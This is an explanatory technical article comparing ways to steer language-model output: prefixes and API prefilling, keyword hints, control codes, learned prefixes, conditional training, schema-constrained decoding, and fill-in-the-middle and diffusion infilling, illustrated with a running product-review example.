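# Steering language-model generation by conditioning on partial target content: hints, prefixes and control codes compared

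## What a prefix, a hint and a control code are

A language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which small piece of text comes next. Users usually direct it by writing a request, but they can also supply information about the text they want: its opening words, a few words it should contain, or a label such as the star rating of a review. Any such information is a steering signal. The text it describes is the target, which is either a text that developers train the model to produce or the text a user wants from it. Research on steering signals is mostly called controllable text generation. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) survey the field in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* and say that the output must meet the stated condition while staying fluent, helpful and varied.

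### How a model writes

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a model continues a sentence that breaks off at "process of knowledge" with six tokens, two of which are commas. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given everything before it. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output, $y_t$ for the output's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one. The probability of the whole output is then a product over its tokens:

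$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is only the chain rule of probability, so it doesn't limit which texts a model can favour. But it does mean that the model chooses the first token before generating any later ones.

The probabilities come from pretraining. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers start with random parameters (the model's internal numbers) and adjust them on a large body of unlabelled text, so that the tokens that come next in the text get higher probabilities. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters further on a smaller, selected dataset, such as requests paired with good answers. Pretrained models can already do many tasks from a written prompt, but according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) they still need some tuning before they follow instructions accurately.

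To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. This is sampling. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, give the example of a question about the capital of Australia: a well-trained model puts most of the probability on Canberra and leaves some for Melbourne, Sydney and other cities, so an occasional draw comes out wrong. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how often. The model computes a score $s_i$ for each token $i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by

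$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A low temperature $T$ concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens. Every token keeps a nonzero probability unless the program also excludes the least likely ones, as many programs do.

A steering signal $c$ enters as one more thing that every step depends on:

$$p(y \mid x, c) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})$$

The formula does not distinguish $c$ from $x$. *Neural Language Generation* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2020) uses $c$ for both, and counts the source sentence of a translation as a condition. The useful distinction is that $x$ sets the task, while $c$ carries information about $y$.

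### Four kinds of signal, shown on one review

For example, the target could be this product review: "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well." The reviewer gave the knife four stars.

A prefix is the literal opening of the target, here the first five words, "A knife is a tool". The model continues from the sixth word.

A hint is some elements of the target that the user supplies as input for the model to use. For the review, these could be the two words "knife" and "job". Elements can be larger than words. Yin, Lieberman and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Take A Hint?*, trained models to read a short story and produce a three-part statement about it, such as "the red team / are capable of / winning the game". Their hints contain one or two of the three parts, each marked with its role. In mathematics, a hint might be the first steps of a solution.

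A control code is a label or short string that names a property of the target, such as "Reviews, Rating: 4.0". It doesn't describe the knife being reviewed, so the same code fits every other four-star review.

A learned prefix is a short sequence of number vectors, rather than words, placed in front of the input. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) train only these vectors, which contain about 0.1 percent as many numbers as the model, and keep the model itself frozen. The model attends to the vectors as if they were earlier tokens. For the running example, a developer could train a set of vectors on many four-star reviews and then put it in front of any request for a review. Li and Liang call the vectors a prefix, but "learned prefix" is used here to distinguish them from the literal opening of a text.

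| Signal | In the example | Part of the output? | Must it appear there literally? | Special training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | "A knife is a tool" | Yes | It always does, since the user wrote it | None |
| Hint | "knife", "job" | No | It should, but nothing enforces this | Usually; a model tuned on instructions accepts a hint worded as a request |
| Control code | "Reviews, Rating: 4.0" | No | No; the text only has to fit the label | Yes, on texts that carry the label |
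| Learned prefix | Trained vectors | No | It cannot | Yes, but only of the vectors |

The same string, such as a rating, can be either a signal the user supplies or output the model writes. The knife review is a sample from CTRL, the model that Keskar and colleagues trained with control codes. They supplied the code "Reviews" and the opening "A knife", and the model wrote the rest, including a line with "Rating: 4.0" after the first sentence. In other samples, they put a rating in front as part of the code.

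The words "hard" and "soft" are confusing because papers use them in at least three ways. Yin and colleagues call prompts made of words hard and prompts made of vectors soft. Liang and colleagues call control over specific content, such as keywords, hard, and control over sentiment or style soft. For Gârbacea and Mei, every output must satisfy a hard constraint, while a soft constraint steers the text towards the given words, some of which may not appear. A keyword hint is therefore hard in Liang and colleagues' sense but often soft in Gârbacea and Mei's.

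### Why a prefix needs no training and a hint does

Suppose the user fixes the first $k$ tokens. The remaining tokens then have the probability

$$p(y_{>k} \mid x, y_{\le k}) = \prod_{t>k} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and the model already computes every factor on the right. Continuing from "A knife is a tool" yields the same texts, in the same proportions, as running the unsteered model a great many times and keeping only the outputs that happened to open with those five words. The effect on what follows can be strong. Li and Liang's illustration is that "Barack" in the context makes "Obama" much likelier as the next word.

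A required word is harder, because it may belong to a part of the text that does not exist yet. Let $b(y)$ be 1 if the output contains "job" and 0 if it does not. The ideal steered distribution would be

$$g(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, b(y)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the chance that the unsteered model uses the word anyway. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, take $g$ as their standard: it drops every text without the word and leaves the relative odds of the others alone. To sample from $g$ token by token, a model would need to know at each step how likely "job" is to turn up later, and ordinary next-token probabilities do not contain that number. Kim and colleagues prove that for some models and some easily checked properties no efficient token-by-token model matches $g$ exactly, provided that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems with easily checked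 solutions have no fast method for finding them). Their proof uses a contrived case, texts that state a hard problem and then propose a solution. They argue that the difficulty is widespread in practice too.

A program can exclude a word simply by removing its token from the list at every step. The word then never appears, but the result still differs from $g$. Matching $g$ would require making an opening rare if it almost always leads to the banned word, but removing the word later leaves that opening as common as before.

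For hints and control codes, then, developers usually rely on training to bring $p(y \mid x, c)$ somewhere near the ideal.

### Signals computed from a target, and ordinary instructions

Training of this sort needs pairs of a signal and a text that fits it. One way to get them is to start from the text and compute the signal. In *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took sentences from a large web collection and computed conditions that each one already met. A tagging program picked out nouns and verbs, and a random portion of these became the keywords. Another program counted the words and gave a range five words wide. Classifiers labelled the sentiment. The knife review would get something like the keywords "knife" and "job", a length between 10 and 15 words, and a positive sentiment. The researchers made a million such pairs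 for each of five families of condition. Training on texts paired with signals computed from those texts is called conditional training.

By contrast, an ordinary instruction is written before its answer, which may or may not fulfil it. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, point out that when developers have a strong model answer complicated instructions, many answers break some of the conditions, and the next model learns from the faulty pairs. They instead used a language model and a few scripts to list conditions that existing answers already satisfied, then added these to the original requests, about seven per request across 13,500 examples. A length range or keyword found this way is true of its text by construction, but a sentiment label can be wrong if the classifier that assigned it makes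 a mistake.

The two are hard to tell apart once developers put a computed signal into plain words, as both of these teams did. Zhou and colleagues' templates produce sentences such as "Write something with positive sentiment", which a program could have derived from a finished text or a customer could have typed. When the model is in use, there is no finished text to compute a signal from, so every signal describes what someone wants. The two can still differ in content, because a signal computed from a known target can include things that a user would not have, such as the first half of a correct proof.

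The boundary of what counts as a prefix is also unclear. A user can write the five opening words into the output and let the model continue, or can ask for a review that begins with those words. In the second case the model has to reproduce the opening itself, and it may fail. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used the second form, testing models on rules that included exact opening text.

### When the property is certain and when it is only likelier

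For every method that follows, the question is when supplying $c$ guarantees that the output has the property, and when it only makes this more likely. A prefix guarantees the opening, because the output starts with it. But it no more guarantees that the rest of the review stays favourable, or even stays about knives, than any other signal does.

*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, included a single requested keyword 98 percent of the time. Success rates fall as the number of requests grows. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) reviews a 2025 experiment in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report; at 500, the best of 20 models included 68 percent of them. Eliav gave five models, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules at once, and by 80 rules no model produced a single fully correct reply.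 If each of 80 requests had an independent 98 percent chance of success, all of them would succeed together about one time in five, so the accumulation of small, independent risks probably doesn't fully explain the result. Harder rules may be part of the reason, since Eliav's set also contained word-count ranges and paragraph counts, and GPT-4o did markedly worse on counting tasks than on keywords even when it had only one instruction to follow.

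Training alone cannot guarantee that a text meets the condition because, as Kim and colleagues note, fine-tuning never brings the probability of a token to exactly zero. In their experiment, the text had to contain the word "amazing". Gemma-2B, a small open model, used the word in 0.23 percent of its 30-token samples before training and in 41.6 percent after training aimed at $g$. They then discarded every sample without the word, so each accepted text took between two and three drafts on average. Asking for the word in the prompt also raised the share a great deal, with no training, but it had side effects, or changes that were not requested. The word crowded into the early part of the text, and the samples resembled one another more.

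Discarding failures only works if a program can detect them. A text search is enough for "knife" and "job", but for "Rating: 4.0" someone has to decide what makes a text read like a four-star review, and that decision affects the score. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, used shared data to re-test 12 systems that steer sentiment, topic or keywords. They averaged three classifiers for sentiment and for topic, because classifiers can give very different results on the same texts. Most results were worse than the systems' developers had reported.

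## How training on labelled targets produces control

Conditional training follows the same recipe whatever the signal looks like. Developers take a finished text $y$, compute a signal $c = g(y)$ from it, and put $c$ into the model's input, alongside the task input $x$ if there is one. Then they train the model to predict the text by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y^{k}_t \mid x^{k}, c^{k}, y^{k}_{<t})$$

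Here $k$ indexes the training examples and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. This quantity, the loss, is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token. At generation, the user chooses $c$ instead. For the knife review, $g$ could return the star rating, and someone who wants another favourable review would type "Rating: 4.0".

A label doesn't have to mean anything beforehand, because the model learns its meaning from the texts that carry it. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. When they replaced every domain name with a random string, the model reached the same average score on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning as one trained with the real names. Those tests measure general ability rather than control, but the result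 suggests that labels only need to group texts consistently.

### Choices in building the pairs

The easiest labels to obtain come from the structure of websites. For CTRL, Keskar and colleagues labelled 140 GB of text with the site or forum it came from and, for part of the data, the full web address. Gao and colleagues also tried having a language model write a two- or three-word topic for each document. This labelling took about 1,500 hours of GPU time, roughly as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model, and the scores were about the same as with domain names.

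A web address shows where a text came from, which is at best a rough guide to its quality. So in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier that estimates how likely a sentence is to be toxic. They marked sentences that scored below a threshold as good and the rest as bad. For Python code, they used a style checker instead. Yin and colleagues needed no classifier for their hints, which they drew at random from the parts of the target statement.

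Developers also have to decide how much text each signal covers. In CTRL, every training sequence is 256 or 512 tokens long and begins with the code for its source. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence, or each line of code, worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. This is plausible for toxicity, because a single label poorly describes a long, polite article that contains one insult, whereas sentence labels mark where the insult is.

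Then there is the question of whether the label's own tokens count in the loss. By the chain rule,

$$\log p(c, y \mid x) = \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(y \mid x, c)$$

so counting them adds a second task, predicting the label, and leaves the original one as it was. Korbak and colleagues did count them. Their model could therefore write labels as well as read them, and might have marked its own next sentence as bad. To prevent this when generating ordinary text, they supplied one "good" label at the start and set the probability of both labels to zero from then on. Gao and colleagues left the label tokens out of the loss, because counting them slightly lowered test scores in preliminary experiments.

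### Signal dropout

Signal dropout means leaving the signal, such as a label, out of some training examples so that the model also works without it. Gao and colleagues trained a model only on labelled pages and tested it without labels. It averaged 50.3 on ten tests, against 55.7 for ordinary training. With labels missing from 10 percent of the data throughout training, the average was 56.4. Saving the unlabelled data for a final phase of training gave 56.7, but each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 56.4 and 56.7 may not mean much.

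The right amount of dropout seems to depend on the purpose. Korbak and colleagues left labels off only 1 percent of sentences. This brought the model's predictions slightly closer to those of GPT-3, a much larger model used as a measure of general ability, with a negligible loss of control. They suspect that unlabelled text had been unfamiliar to the model when every training sentence had a label. Yin and colleagues gave a hint in only about half of the training examples so that the model would keep using the story and its own knowledge.

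### Why the label changes the output

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the effect of a label with a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit text. Write $f$ for the source. Without a label, the model has to infer the source from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over the possibilities:

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_f p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, f)\; p(f \mid x, y_{<t})$$

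The last factor, the probability the model assigns to each possible source, depends only on the context, so whoever writes the context sets it.

Suppose the next token is "lol" with probability 0.10 in Reddit text and 0.001 in Wikipedia text, and that the context so far makes Reddit 5 percent likely. The model then gives "lol" a probability of

$$0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.006$$

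Now someone adds a sentence that is 50 times likelier on Reddit than on Wikipedia. By Bayes' rule, the odds on Reddit rise from $0.05/0.95$ to 50 times that, or about 2.63 to 1, which is a belief of 0.72. The probability of "lol" becomes

$$0.72 \times 0.10 + 0.28 \times 0.001 \approx 0.073$$

One sentence has made the word about twelve times more likely. If a model has the code "Wikipedia" in its input and assigns that source a probability of 1, the sentence can't change that probability. The model uses only the Wikipedia term, so the word's probability stays at 0.001.

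Real networks may fall short of this, and sometimes they should, for example when labels contain errors. If 1 in 100 texts labelled "Wikipedia" reads like Reddit, a model that fits the data perfectly still starts by assigning Reddit a probability of 1 percent, and the added sentence raises that to 34 percent.

| Label in the input | Probability of "lol" before the sentence | After it |
|---|---|---|
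| None | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| "Wikipedia", always correct | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| "Wikipedia", wrong for 1 text in 100 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

A small rate of labelling errors thus restores much of the context's influence, even if the model fits its training data correctly. Perfect labels wouldn't guarantee that the code outweighs the context either. Reddit-style text hardly ever follows a correct "Wikipedia" code in training, so the loss barely constrains what the network does in that case. The code and the context are usually tokens in the same input, and nothing forces the network to give one more weight than the other. The example also assumes that only the source affects the probability of "lol". That probability should be higher than 0.001 in a Wikipedia article about internet slang, and the network has to distinguish an article about slang from text written in slang.

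The same equation suggests a drawback. Labelled examples train the model to predict text from a known source, but do little to train it to infer the source. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this on artificial strings. Five choices between two sets of rules gave 32 possible grammars, and the labels revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. The researchers masked the labels in half of the training examples, a high dropout rate. Models trained with labels had a much lower loss when given the label at test time. Without it, their average loss was the same as that of a model trained without labels.

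Given only the first five tokens of a string, though, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 percent of the time, while the model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, the two models succeeded 82 and 83 percent of the time, respectively. Higuchi and colleagues also tried to identify the grammar from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, they did no better than chance for models trained with three or five labels. They conclude that such models need more text to infer the source. This probably explains part of the result, but worse inference should also have raised the loss at early positions, and the losses there were practically identical.

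### How much a model can learn from a signal

A network learns to use the signal only if doing so lowers its loss, and information theory limits how far the loss can fall. Castillo and colleagues derive this limit, using capital letters for random quantities. $C$ is the context, which consists of $x$ and the text so far. The signal, called $c$ in earlier formulas, is now $F$, and $Y$ is the stretch of text to come. The entropy $H(Y \mid C)$ measures how uncertain $Y$ remains, on average, for someone who knows $C$ and all the true probabilities.

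Take a model that sees both $C$ and $F$. Adding and subtracting $\log p(Y \mid C, F)$ inside its expected loss splits the loss into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(Y \mid C, F)\right] = H(Y \mid C, F) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid C, F)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid C, F)\big)\right]$$

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero when they match. So the lowest reachable loss is $H(Y \mid C, F)$. For a model that ignores the signal, the same step gives a floor of $H(Y \mid C)$. Subtracting one floor from the other gives what the signal adds to the context, a quantity known as conditional mutual information and written $I$:

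$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F) = I(Y; F \mid C)$$

A model can reduce its expected loss below $H(Y \mid C)$ only by making its predictions depend on $F$, and a user later uses that dependence to steer generation.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the gap also equals $H(F \mid C) - H(F \mid C, Y)$ and can't exceed $H(F \mid C)$, the uncertainty about the signal given the context. In the Reddit example, a 5 percent belief leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the source, so the code can lower the expected loss over the rest of the text by at most that much. After a page of encyclopaedic prose has brought the belief down to 0.1 percent, only about 0.01 bits remain. A signal that the context already reveals therefore teaches the model very little, and the incentive to use the code is strongest at the start of a text and weakens as the text reveals its source.

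Developers can make the signal more useful for prediction, relative to the preceding text, by making that text less informative. For their Mancelle models, which receive the signal through a separate input, Castillo and colleagues cut training documents at 15 percent of the boundaries between segments and shuffled the continuations. The preceding text then often doesn't help predict what follows, but the signal still does. In a small-scale comparison, this made the model about 12 percent more steerable at the highest setting, with no change in fluency.

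The loss is lower only in training, where the signal comes from the true continuation. If the model has to guess the signal from the context at generation, the guess adds no new information about the text, and the floor on the loss returns to $H(Y \mid C)$. A signal from the user does add new information, because it specifies what the user wants.

### Signals that give away too much

The size of the gap is a poor guide to how useful a signal is. If the signal were the complete target, $H(Y \mid C, F)$ would be zero and the gap would be as large as possible, but the model could reach the minimum loss by copying. It would learn nothing about expanding a partial hint into a full text, and the user would have to write the full text at generation.

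Yin and colleagues' hints give only two of the statement's three parts, so that the model still has to work out the third from the story. If the hint is "the red team / are capable of", the model has to infer that they are capable of winning the game. Castillo and colleagues instead varied how much they told the model. Their signals list features of the coming text, and they drew a new number of features for every segment because a model trained on a fixed number might work only with exactly that many.

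Signals can also reveal an answer without stating it. Castillo and colleagues computed features from the true answers to multiple-choice exam questions and gave them to an earlier version of their larger model, which got 92 percent of the questions right. The finished model, which had to predict its own features, got 35 percent. The researchers attribute the higher score to leakage rather than ability. A low training loss can mislead in the same way, because it may depend on a signal that won't be available when the model is in use.

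### Correlation and intervention

Each signal in the training data, such as a control code, came from a text that somebody had written about a particular subject for particular readers, and nobody chose it separately. A user who sets the code intervenes by changing it while keeping the input the same. The model has learned which texts go with a code, so changing the code may not have the effect it should.

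Changing a control code can have side effects, because the model correctly reproduces the other traits that go with that code in the training data. Suppose four-star reviews in the data tend to be longer than five-star ones. A user who changes the code from five stars to four may want the same review with less enthusiasm, but the new review will probably also be longer.

Rare pairs of input and code cause a different problem, which *FAST* (Chai, Pryzant and colleagues, 2022) describes for news headlines. Longer articles tend to have longer headlines, and an article's subject also affects headline length. If $a$ is the property that the code names, here a short or long headline, then $p(a \mid x) \neq p(a)$, because the article $x$ partly predicts the length. A model can therefore rely on the article and make little use of the code without much increase in training loss. The model in *FAST*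 did follow the code less often when the code contradicted the length of the original headline.

Chai and colleagues compare this to confounding in causal inference, where a hidden common cause distorts the apparent effect of a treatment. The comparison is a little loose, because the article isn't hidden from the model. With enough examples of every article-length pair, a good enough model would learn the right $p(y \mid x, c)$ however strongly articles and lengths were correlated. The problem arises because some pairs have few examples. For a pair with none, the data don't define $p(y \mid x, c)$ at all, and the output depends on how the network generalises.

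A model sometimes generalises well to combinations of codes it did not see in training. Keskar and colleagues combined the code for a diet forum with the codes for translation between English and German, and CTRL wrote several coherent lines of translated text. The translation data contained only shuffled single lines, so the model had apparently taken the multi-line form from the forum and the task from the translation codes. But this is one published sample, so it doesn't show how often such combinations work, and training doesn't guarantee that another untried pair will work.

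Changing the data is a more dependable remedy. Chai and colleagues first weighted each training example by $1/p(a \mid x)$, so that a short headline counts for more if the article would normally have a long one. Weighting can't add combinations of article and headline length that are missing from the data, so in their second method a model writes headlines for those combinations, and the researchers retrain on the ones that have the requested length.

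## Writing part of the answer in advance: openings and gaps

A prefix is the simplest steering signal to provide because the user only has to write the first words of the model's reply, which developers call prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended it for controlling the format of a reply, skipping introductions and keeping a model in character during role-play. Anthropic's newer models don't accept a prefix, but several Chinese developers still offer the feature.

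### One opening brace

Suppose a program extracts the product and star rating from thousands of reviews by sending each one to a model and asking for the answer in JSON, a data format that puts named fields between braces. For the knife review, the answer should be `{"product": "knife", "rating": 4}`. A chat model may instead begin with "Here is the requested JSON:", and a program that expects a brace will fail. Anthropic's remedy was to write an opening brace at the start of the model's reply. The model continues from the brace, so it is much more likely to write a field name next than an introduction.

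Suppose a model opens 60 percent of its replies with a brace, and a program can read 95 percent of those replies but none of the others. Without a prefix, the program can read 57 percent of all replies. Prefilling the brace raises this to 95 percent, because it has the same effect as discarding every reply that opens differently. The other 5 percent still fail because of errors later in the reply, such as a missing field, a rating written as a word or a remark after the closing brace.

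An example in Alibaba Cloud's *Partial mode* shows the last of these problems. The user asks for a photo caption and supplies the opening "Today I discovered a hidden-gem café". The model completes the caption with three hashtags, then writes "Hope you like this caption!" and offers to make changes. The prefix kept the model from introducing the caption but not from commenting on it afterwards.

The service may return only the new text, as Moonshot AI warns users of its Kimi models, so the program has to put the brace back before reading the result. The prefix may also end where a token normally wouldn't. If the vocabulary has a single token for a brace followed by a quotation mark, and the model usually writes that token, then the brace rarely appeared as a separate token there in training, and the 95 percent in the example may not hold exactly.

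### Chat formats and hidden reasoning

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues a prefix like any other text. A chat model also continues a single text, but that text contains markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Normally, the program that runs the model closes the user's turn, adds the marker that opens the reply and lets the model write. To prefill, the program has to put the user's opening for the reply after that marker and leave the turn unfinished. If it closed the turn, the reply would be complete and the model would probably start another one.

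Huawei Cloud, which hosts DeepSeek's V3.2 model, has two settings that let users write the start of the model's reply. One makes the model continue the last message, and the other controls whether the program opens a new reply. In Huawei Cloud's example, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and starts the reply with an equals sign.

Chat models can continue a supplied opening without extra training. But few replies in their training data begin with openings the model would hardly ever write itself, so what follows such an opening depends on how the network generalises. A supplied opening can also make a model depart from behaviour its developers trained into it.

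Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, often hidden from the user, so the reply starts partway through what the model generates. If the program inserts the prefix straight after the user's turn, the model can't reason before its reply begins. The program could instead insert the prefix after the reasoning, but the reasoning may have led to an answer that doesn't fit the prefix.

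Alibaba Cloud doesn't support prefixes when a model is in thinking mode, its name for this kind of reasoning, but Moonshot AI supports them on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reasons by default. A program that resumes an interrupted reply has to send the earlier reasoning back along with the prefix. If the model reached its token limit while still reasoning, there is no reply text to use as a prefix, and the model has to start again.

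### Where prefilling is still available

Moonshot AI calls its version Partial Mode. The user adds a last message in the model's role and marks it as partial. Moonshot AI suggests this for customer-service replies that must begin with a fixed greeting, replies cut short by a token limit, and role-play, where the prefix can include the character's name. For long conversations, it also recommends repeating the character's description, especially once the model starts to deviate from it.

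Alibaba Cloud uses the same kind of flag. Its March 2026 list covers many Qwen models, including Qwen3-Max and, with thinking off, Qwen3.5-Plus. DeepSeek has a similar feature called chat prefix completion, which a Go library's documentation on pkg.go.dev lists for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Anthropic removed prefilling with its Claude 4.6 models. A request that ends with a partly written reply now returns an error, although earlier turns may still contain replies that the user wrote. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that most uses no longer need prefilling because models have become more intelligent and better at following instructions.

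The restriction also applies to the newest models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, accepts a prefix when thinking is off. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* says that its successor rejects one even then, and recommends a replacement for each common use:

| Use of the prefix | Anthropic's replacement | What the user can no longer count on |
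|---|---|---|
| Fixing the output format | Structured outputs, or a tool with a field that accepts only listed values | With a tool, that the model will call it |
| Skipping the introduction | An instruction in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to answer directly | That the reply starts with the answer |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the interrupted reply and asks the model to go on | That the new text joins on without repeating anything |
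| Repeating context | A reminder in the user's message | That the model will read the reminder as its own earlier words |

Most of these replace a guaranteed opening with a request. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may still occasionally write an introduction, and advises developers to remove it afterwards. Tools (functions that a model can call, here to report a category) have a similar weakness on newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, that model rejects requests that force a tool call, so it can answer without calling the tool. A request may well be enough for a capable model, but Anthropic's guides give no failure rates for either method.

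### Restricting the tokens with a schema

Structured outputs are the exception, because they enforce the format. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields of the answer and the type of value each one takes. As Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes, the service compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next, and applies it while the model is generating. At each step, the program removes every token that would break the rules and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Write $A$ for the set of tokens that the grammar allows after the text so far. Each allowed token then has the probability

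$$p'(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in A} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and every other token has probability zero. If the schema says that the rating is a whole number, the model can't write "four" after the field name, however likely that word was. A prefilled brace makes such a mistake less likely at best, because it only changes the context from which the model predicts.

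The grammar guarantees the form of an answer but not its content. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.90 to the quotation mark that begins "four", 0.06 to the digit 4, 0.02 to the digit 5, and 0 to other digits. Once the program rules out the quotation mark, the probability of 4 rises to 0.75 and that of 5 to 0.25. One draw in four then produces a wrong rating in valid JSON, although the unrestricted model would have written "four" about nine times in ten. Anthropic's service also adds a description of the required format to the model's instructions. This should make the allowed tokens likely before the filter acts, so the method combines restriction with an ordinary request.

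The guarantee has exceptions. A refusal takes precedence over the schema, and a reply that reaches its token limit may stop before the closing brace. When a field accepts only listed words, the service doesn't guarantee their capitalisation. It also doesn't support minimum and maximum values, but a developer could restrict a rating to whole numbers from 1 to 5 by listing them.

Hidden reasoning causes less trouble with a grammar than with prefilling, because the grammar applies only to the final answer. The model can reason in any form and then write JSON. But the two methods don't combine well. Anthropic lists prefilling as incompatible with JSON outputs, even for models that accept each feature separately, and Moonshot AI warns that mixing Partial Mode with its JSON setting may give unexpected results.

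### Moving a gap to the end

A programmer who is editing the middle of a file already has text on both sides of the cursor. An ordinary left-to-right model can use only the text before it. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, got around this by changing the order of the training text and leaving the network as it was. They cut a document into three pieces and moved the middle one to the end. If the missing piece of the knife review is "and this one does", the training text becomes:

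> *(marker: text before)* A knife is a tool *(marker: text after)* the job well. *(marker: middle)* and this one does *(end marker)*

The model still predicts one token after another, but by the time it reaches the missing words, it has seen both sides. Write $a$ for the text before the gap, $b$ for the text after it and $m$ for the middle. Training on the new order teaches the model the factors in

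$$p(a, b, m) = p(a)\; p(b \mid a)\; p(m \mid a, b)$$

and the last factor is the one needed to fill a gap. To use it, a program supplies everything up to the middle marker and lets the model write until it produces the end marker, which signals that the new text has reached the part after the gap. The program then puts the pieces back in their original order. The text on both sides is certain to appear, but the join may be poor. Bavarian and colleagues note that a model which fails to produce the end marker within a reasonable length is often struggling to connect the two sides, and that such samples tend to be worse.

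Training a model to fill gaps is a form of conditional training in which the signal is the text after the gap, cut from the same document as the target. Bavarian and colleagues rearranged half of the documents and left the rest in their normal order, so that the unchanged half worked like signal dropout. They computed the loss on all three pieces: the text before the gap, the missing text and the text after it. Preliminary experiments suggested that this was crucial for keeping the model's ordinary abilities, probably because the surrounding text is also useful training material.

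They cut the documents at random character positions before dividing them into tokens, so a gap could begin inside a word. In half of the rearranged documents, they placed the text that follows the gap before the text that precedes it. With this order, an editing program can reuse its stored computations for the text after the cursor as the user types more text before it. This order also did slightly better in tests of gap filling.

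To test whether training on rearranged documents made models worse at predicting normal text, the researchers trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without such documents. They did this separately for code and ordinary language, using 100 billion tokens per model. The models trained on the mixture predicted normal text as well as the others, although they had seen only half of their documents in the normal order. They also had a lower loss on rearranged test documents. Models that learned to fill gaps later, through fine-tuning, needed significant extra computation to reach similar performance.

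The researchers call the skill "free" only in the sense that learning it does not reduce ordinary left-to-right ability. How well a model filled gaps depended strongly on the training settings, and this was often not visible in the loss. Models with almost the same loss could perform very differently when they filled gaps in short Python functions and the researchers ran tests on the completed code.

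The result is from 2022 and covers models that are small by current standards, but the method is still used. DeepSeek's *FIM Completion API (Beta)* offers gap filling on two models, including V4 Pro. The user sends the text before the gap and, optionally, the text after it.

### Filling any position with a diffusion model

Diffusion language models can fill gaps without rearranging the text. In the common masked type, developers hide a random share of the tokens in each training text, and the model learns to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write a new text, the program starts with a row of masked positions. The model predicts all of them at once, the program keeps some of the predictions, and the process repeats until no masks remain.

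To fill a gap, the program keeps the known text fixed and masks only the missing part. The known tokens can be anywhere, so a user could fix "knife" as the second word and "job" as the eleventh and have the model write the rest. Both words would then be certain to appear, which an ordinary hint doesn't guarantee, but the user would have to choose their positions in advance.

Gap length is also a problem. A left-to-right model stops when it produces the end marker, but a basic diffusion model has to fill exactly as many positions as the program masked. If each word is one token, "and this one does" needs four positions. The phrase doesn't fit if the program masked only two, and if it masked eight, the model has to find a longer wording.

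This fixed length seems to explain much of the weakness of diffusion models at filling gaps in code. *DreamOn* (2026) lets the model change the number of positions during generation, which raised scores by an average of 26.4 percentage points over ordinary diffusion models. With this change, two diffusion models with 7 billion parameters, DiffuCoder and DreamCoder, matched Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a left-to-right model of the same size, and outperformed it when several lines were missing.

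Another approach is to estimate the right length before filling the gap. *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (2026) does this from the model's confidence, after correcting for a bias towards certain lengths that the researchers measured on 100 examples. The gaps in its tests on ordinary prose were only two to eight tokens long, so those tests provide little evidence about how well the method works for missing paragraphs.

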